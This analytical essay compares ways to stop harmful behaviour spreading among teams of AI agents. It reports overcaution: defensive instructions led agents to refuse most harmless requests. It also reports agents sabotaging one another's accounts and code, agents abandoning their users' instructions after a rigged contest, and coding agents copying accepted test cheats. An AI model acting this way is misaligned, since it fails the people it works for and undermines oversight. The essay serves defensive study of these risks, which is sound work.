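With the August version of GPT-4o, the active instruction prevented every explosion, but agents refused five out of six harmless requests. Judged on security alone, this instruction would have ranked among the best defenses. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both instructions seem to have made the agents less safe and less cooperative.

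The false memories had almost no effect on cooperation, and the active version prevented the most explosions on average. So improving security does not have to reduce cooperation much, despite the "tax" in the paper's title. One possible reason is that a memory gives the agent a concrete example of a malicious message, while a general instruction to be alert makes it guess what counts as suspicious. Planting false memories conflicts with keeping accurate records of where entries came from, but an operator could use a record of a real refusal instead.

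The defenses also reduced the spread of the attack. With the passive instruction, GPT-4 Turbo agents sent 2.8 fewer messages that furthered the attack, the largest drop for any model. Agents mostly reworded the malicious message as they passed it on, whereas the action texts in *Mind Viruses* usually spread as exact copies.

These models are now old, and the attacks were simple. With 36 simulations per cell, one explosion more or less changes a result by almost three percentage points, so small differences mean little. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough proxy for getting work done, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge.

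Anthropic's experiments suggest that newer models still have trouble deciding whom to trust. In one, an agent made decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. In another, four agents each had a different part of the evidence, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using the other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Telling agents to be more skeptical might help in the first task, but it would probably hurt in the second, where the group has to believe a lone dissenter.

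The same problem may affect the warning that stopped the planted texts in *Mind Viruses*. It describes a narrower kind of message than Peigné and colleagues' instructions did, so it probably reduces collaboration less, but an operator should measure that loss before relying on the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that planted texts spread less when the opening prompt told agents they had joined a social network. The prompt made them trust the other agent less, and a label with the same effect would presumably weaken the influence of good advice too.

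### Agents that don't know about one another

Keeping agents unaware of one another can cause conflict if they still share something. Inspired by behavior it had seen in real use, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team started three instances of the same model on separate virtual machines and told each to convert the same program, on a fourth machine, to a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The team ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

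The agents soon noticed that something kept undoing their work, and whichever model they ran on, they assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. In some runs one agent won by locking the others out, and in other runs all but one gave up.

Some agents worked out that their rivals simply had different orders. They apologized in files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not always make agents gentler.

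The experiment had no comparison group of agents that knew about one another from the start, so we can't tell how much of the sabotage came from ignorance. The incompatible orders would have caused trouble in any case. Still, the experiment shows the danger of separating agents' contexts while leaving them in control of the same program. The agents could harm one another but had no agreed way to talk, and they ended the conflict through channels that a stricter design might have closed. Separate copies of the program would have prevented the fighting, but someone would still have had to choose a language at the end.

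Open communication didn't always serve the users either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. One agent looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favor its own language, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

Agents can also obstruct one another without hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to share limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A simple shared schedule might have prevented this.

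### Running several model families

Adding a second model family often means adding a weaker model. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed the task scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. This gain is small, but the debate experiments showed that a capable newcomer can help a great deal when one of the original agents is malicious.

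The researchers also found that teams combining strong and weak models from the same developer did better with the strong models as workers than with a strong model as coordinator. But the coordinator reads every other agent's output and writes to all of them. An operator who gives that role to a weaker model may therefore raise productivity but also make the coordinator more susceptible to contagion.

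Each model family also needs its own tuning. The best team structure differed between developers, and so did its cost. In the most elaborate teams, each additional percentage point of success cost about 0.8 cents per trial with OpenAI's models and 2.4 cents with Anthropic's. These prices are out of date, but an operator would still have to find out which prompts and structures suit each model.

The number of test runs grows faster than the number of model families, because how often a reader adopts a source's behavior can differ for every pairing of the two. Two families make four pairings, and three make nine. At about 100 exposures per pairing, a team with three families needs 900 runs for each behavior the operator wants to test. If the operator replaces one of the three models, five of the nine pairings have to be tested again.

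Conflict may also be harder to avoid in a mixed team. Anthropic's three agents always ran on the same model, and a truce required all of them to agree. If two Mythos 5 agents had faced an older model that preferred force, they might have had much less success. Nobody appears to have published a version of the experiment with mixed models.

### Waiting for a check

A quarantine delays useful messages and sometimes blocks them. The quarantine experiments provide some figures for false alarms but few for waiting times, so Kim, Gu and colleagues' counts of reasoning turns serve as a rough substitute. Teams with a coordinator took about 28 turns per task and teams that discussed took 26, compared with 11 for separate agents. Nearly all of the extra turns therefore came from communication itself, and few came from routing everything through one agent. An automatic quarantine gate may likewise add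 little delay in a team that already communicates, but the delay could be far longer if a person has to approve every entry.

Suppose a team of six agents writes 200 notes a week, two of them harmful, and the gate holds back both harmful notes and 5% of the rest. A person then has about 12 notes a week to review, ten of which are fine. That is manageable. At the same rate, a company with 600 agents would have about 1,200 notes a week to review, and a tired reviewer might start approving them without reading them.

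Some messages need to be delivered immediately. For example, "I am changing the database until noon" is useless by the afternoon, and the conflicts between Anthropic's agents show why such messages matter. An operator could let agents post these without delay in a fixed form that contains only the agent's name, the file it is changing and an end time. A program would reject anything else, including advice about failing tests.

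### The six agents under two designs

In the earlier example, six coding agents work one after another, each on a task with a faulty test. Based on Vaid's cheating rates for gpt-5.6-luna, an agent has roughly a 7% chance of cheating when working alone, 4% after seeing only honest work and 94% after seeing an accepted cheat.

Under full separation, each agent has its own copy of the repository and its own notes. Under gated writes, the agents share both, but new notes and code changes become visible only after they pass a check. The table also includes a shared store with no checks for comparison.

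| Design | Chance of at least one cheat | Average number of cheats when there is one | Expected number of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, no gate | 24% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Shared store, gate catches half of cheats | 24% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Shared store, gate catches 80% of cheats | 24% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Full separation | 35% | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A gate that catches 80% of cheats keeps the expected number of cheats about as low as full separation does. This is partly because agents that see only honest work cheat 4% of the time, compared with 7% for agents that see no examples, but that difference could be chance. If the true rate is 7% for both, the expected number with the gate rises to 0.6. The gate would matter much less if all six agents ran on a model like Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests.

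The designs differ more in how much useful knowledge reaches other agents. Suppose the project's parser crashes on empty files, and an agent needs an hour to work out why. If the agents keep separate notes, all six may spend that hour. If a gate releases the first agent's explanation before the next agent starts, the team spends one hour in total. But if all six start on the same morning and a person reviews the notes each evening, the gate saves no time that day.

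Separation also delays the discovery of conflicts. Two agents may rewrite the same function in incompatible ways, and nobody notices until someone combines their work. The combined code needs a check anyway, because agent 1's finished work still contains the disabled test. Checking changes to test files at that point would catch the shortcut under either design. Under gated writes, the same check must also run before other agents can see the code, and a separate check must judge the notes, which is harder.

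### The measures side by side

The costs in this table are the ones most likely to matter for a team like the six agents.

| Measure | Step it acts on | Best evidence | Main failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context isolation | Exposure | Adoption fell sharply when Papadopoulos and colleagues let the seed message only one agent | A forgotten shared service, or finished work that carries the behavior | Repeated work, lost corrections and conflicts over anything still shared |
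| Provenance labels | Adoption | A strong label cut failures to refuse from 84% to 28% in one of Han's frameworks, and Xu and colleagues' program blocked unauthorized actions | An accurate label on bad advice, or a model that ignores the label | Distrust of good advice, and requests for confirmation when a program enforces the label |
| Quarantine | Exposure, and onward transmission when it cuts off an agent | Xie and colleagues' software kept a false claim out of 89–94% of final results | A check that doesn't recognize the behavior or comes too late | Delay, false alarms and time spent on review |
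| Mixed population | Adoption | Mixed groups lost fewer correct answers to a malicious agent in Nilayam and colleagues' debates | Weaknesses that families share, or one very susceptible member | Weaker members, separate tuning and many more pairings to test |
| Warning prompt | Adoption, and recovery when warned agents correct others | None of the four action texts spread among warned agents in *Mind Viruses* | Useful shortcuts that contain no request to pass them on | Possible refusal of harmless requests, as with Peigné and colleagues' broader instructions |
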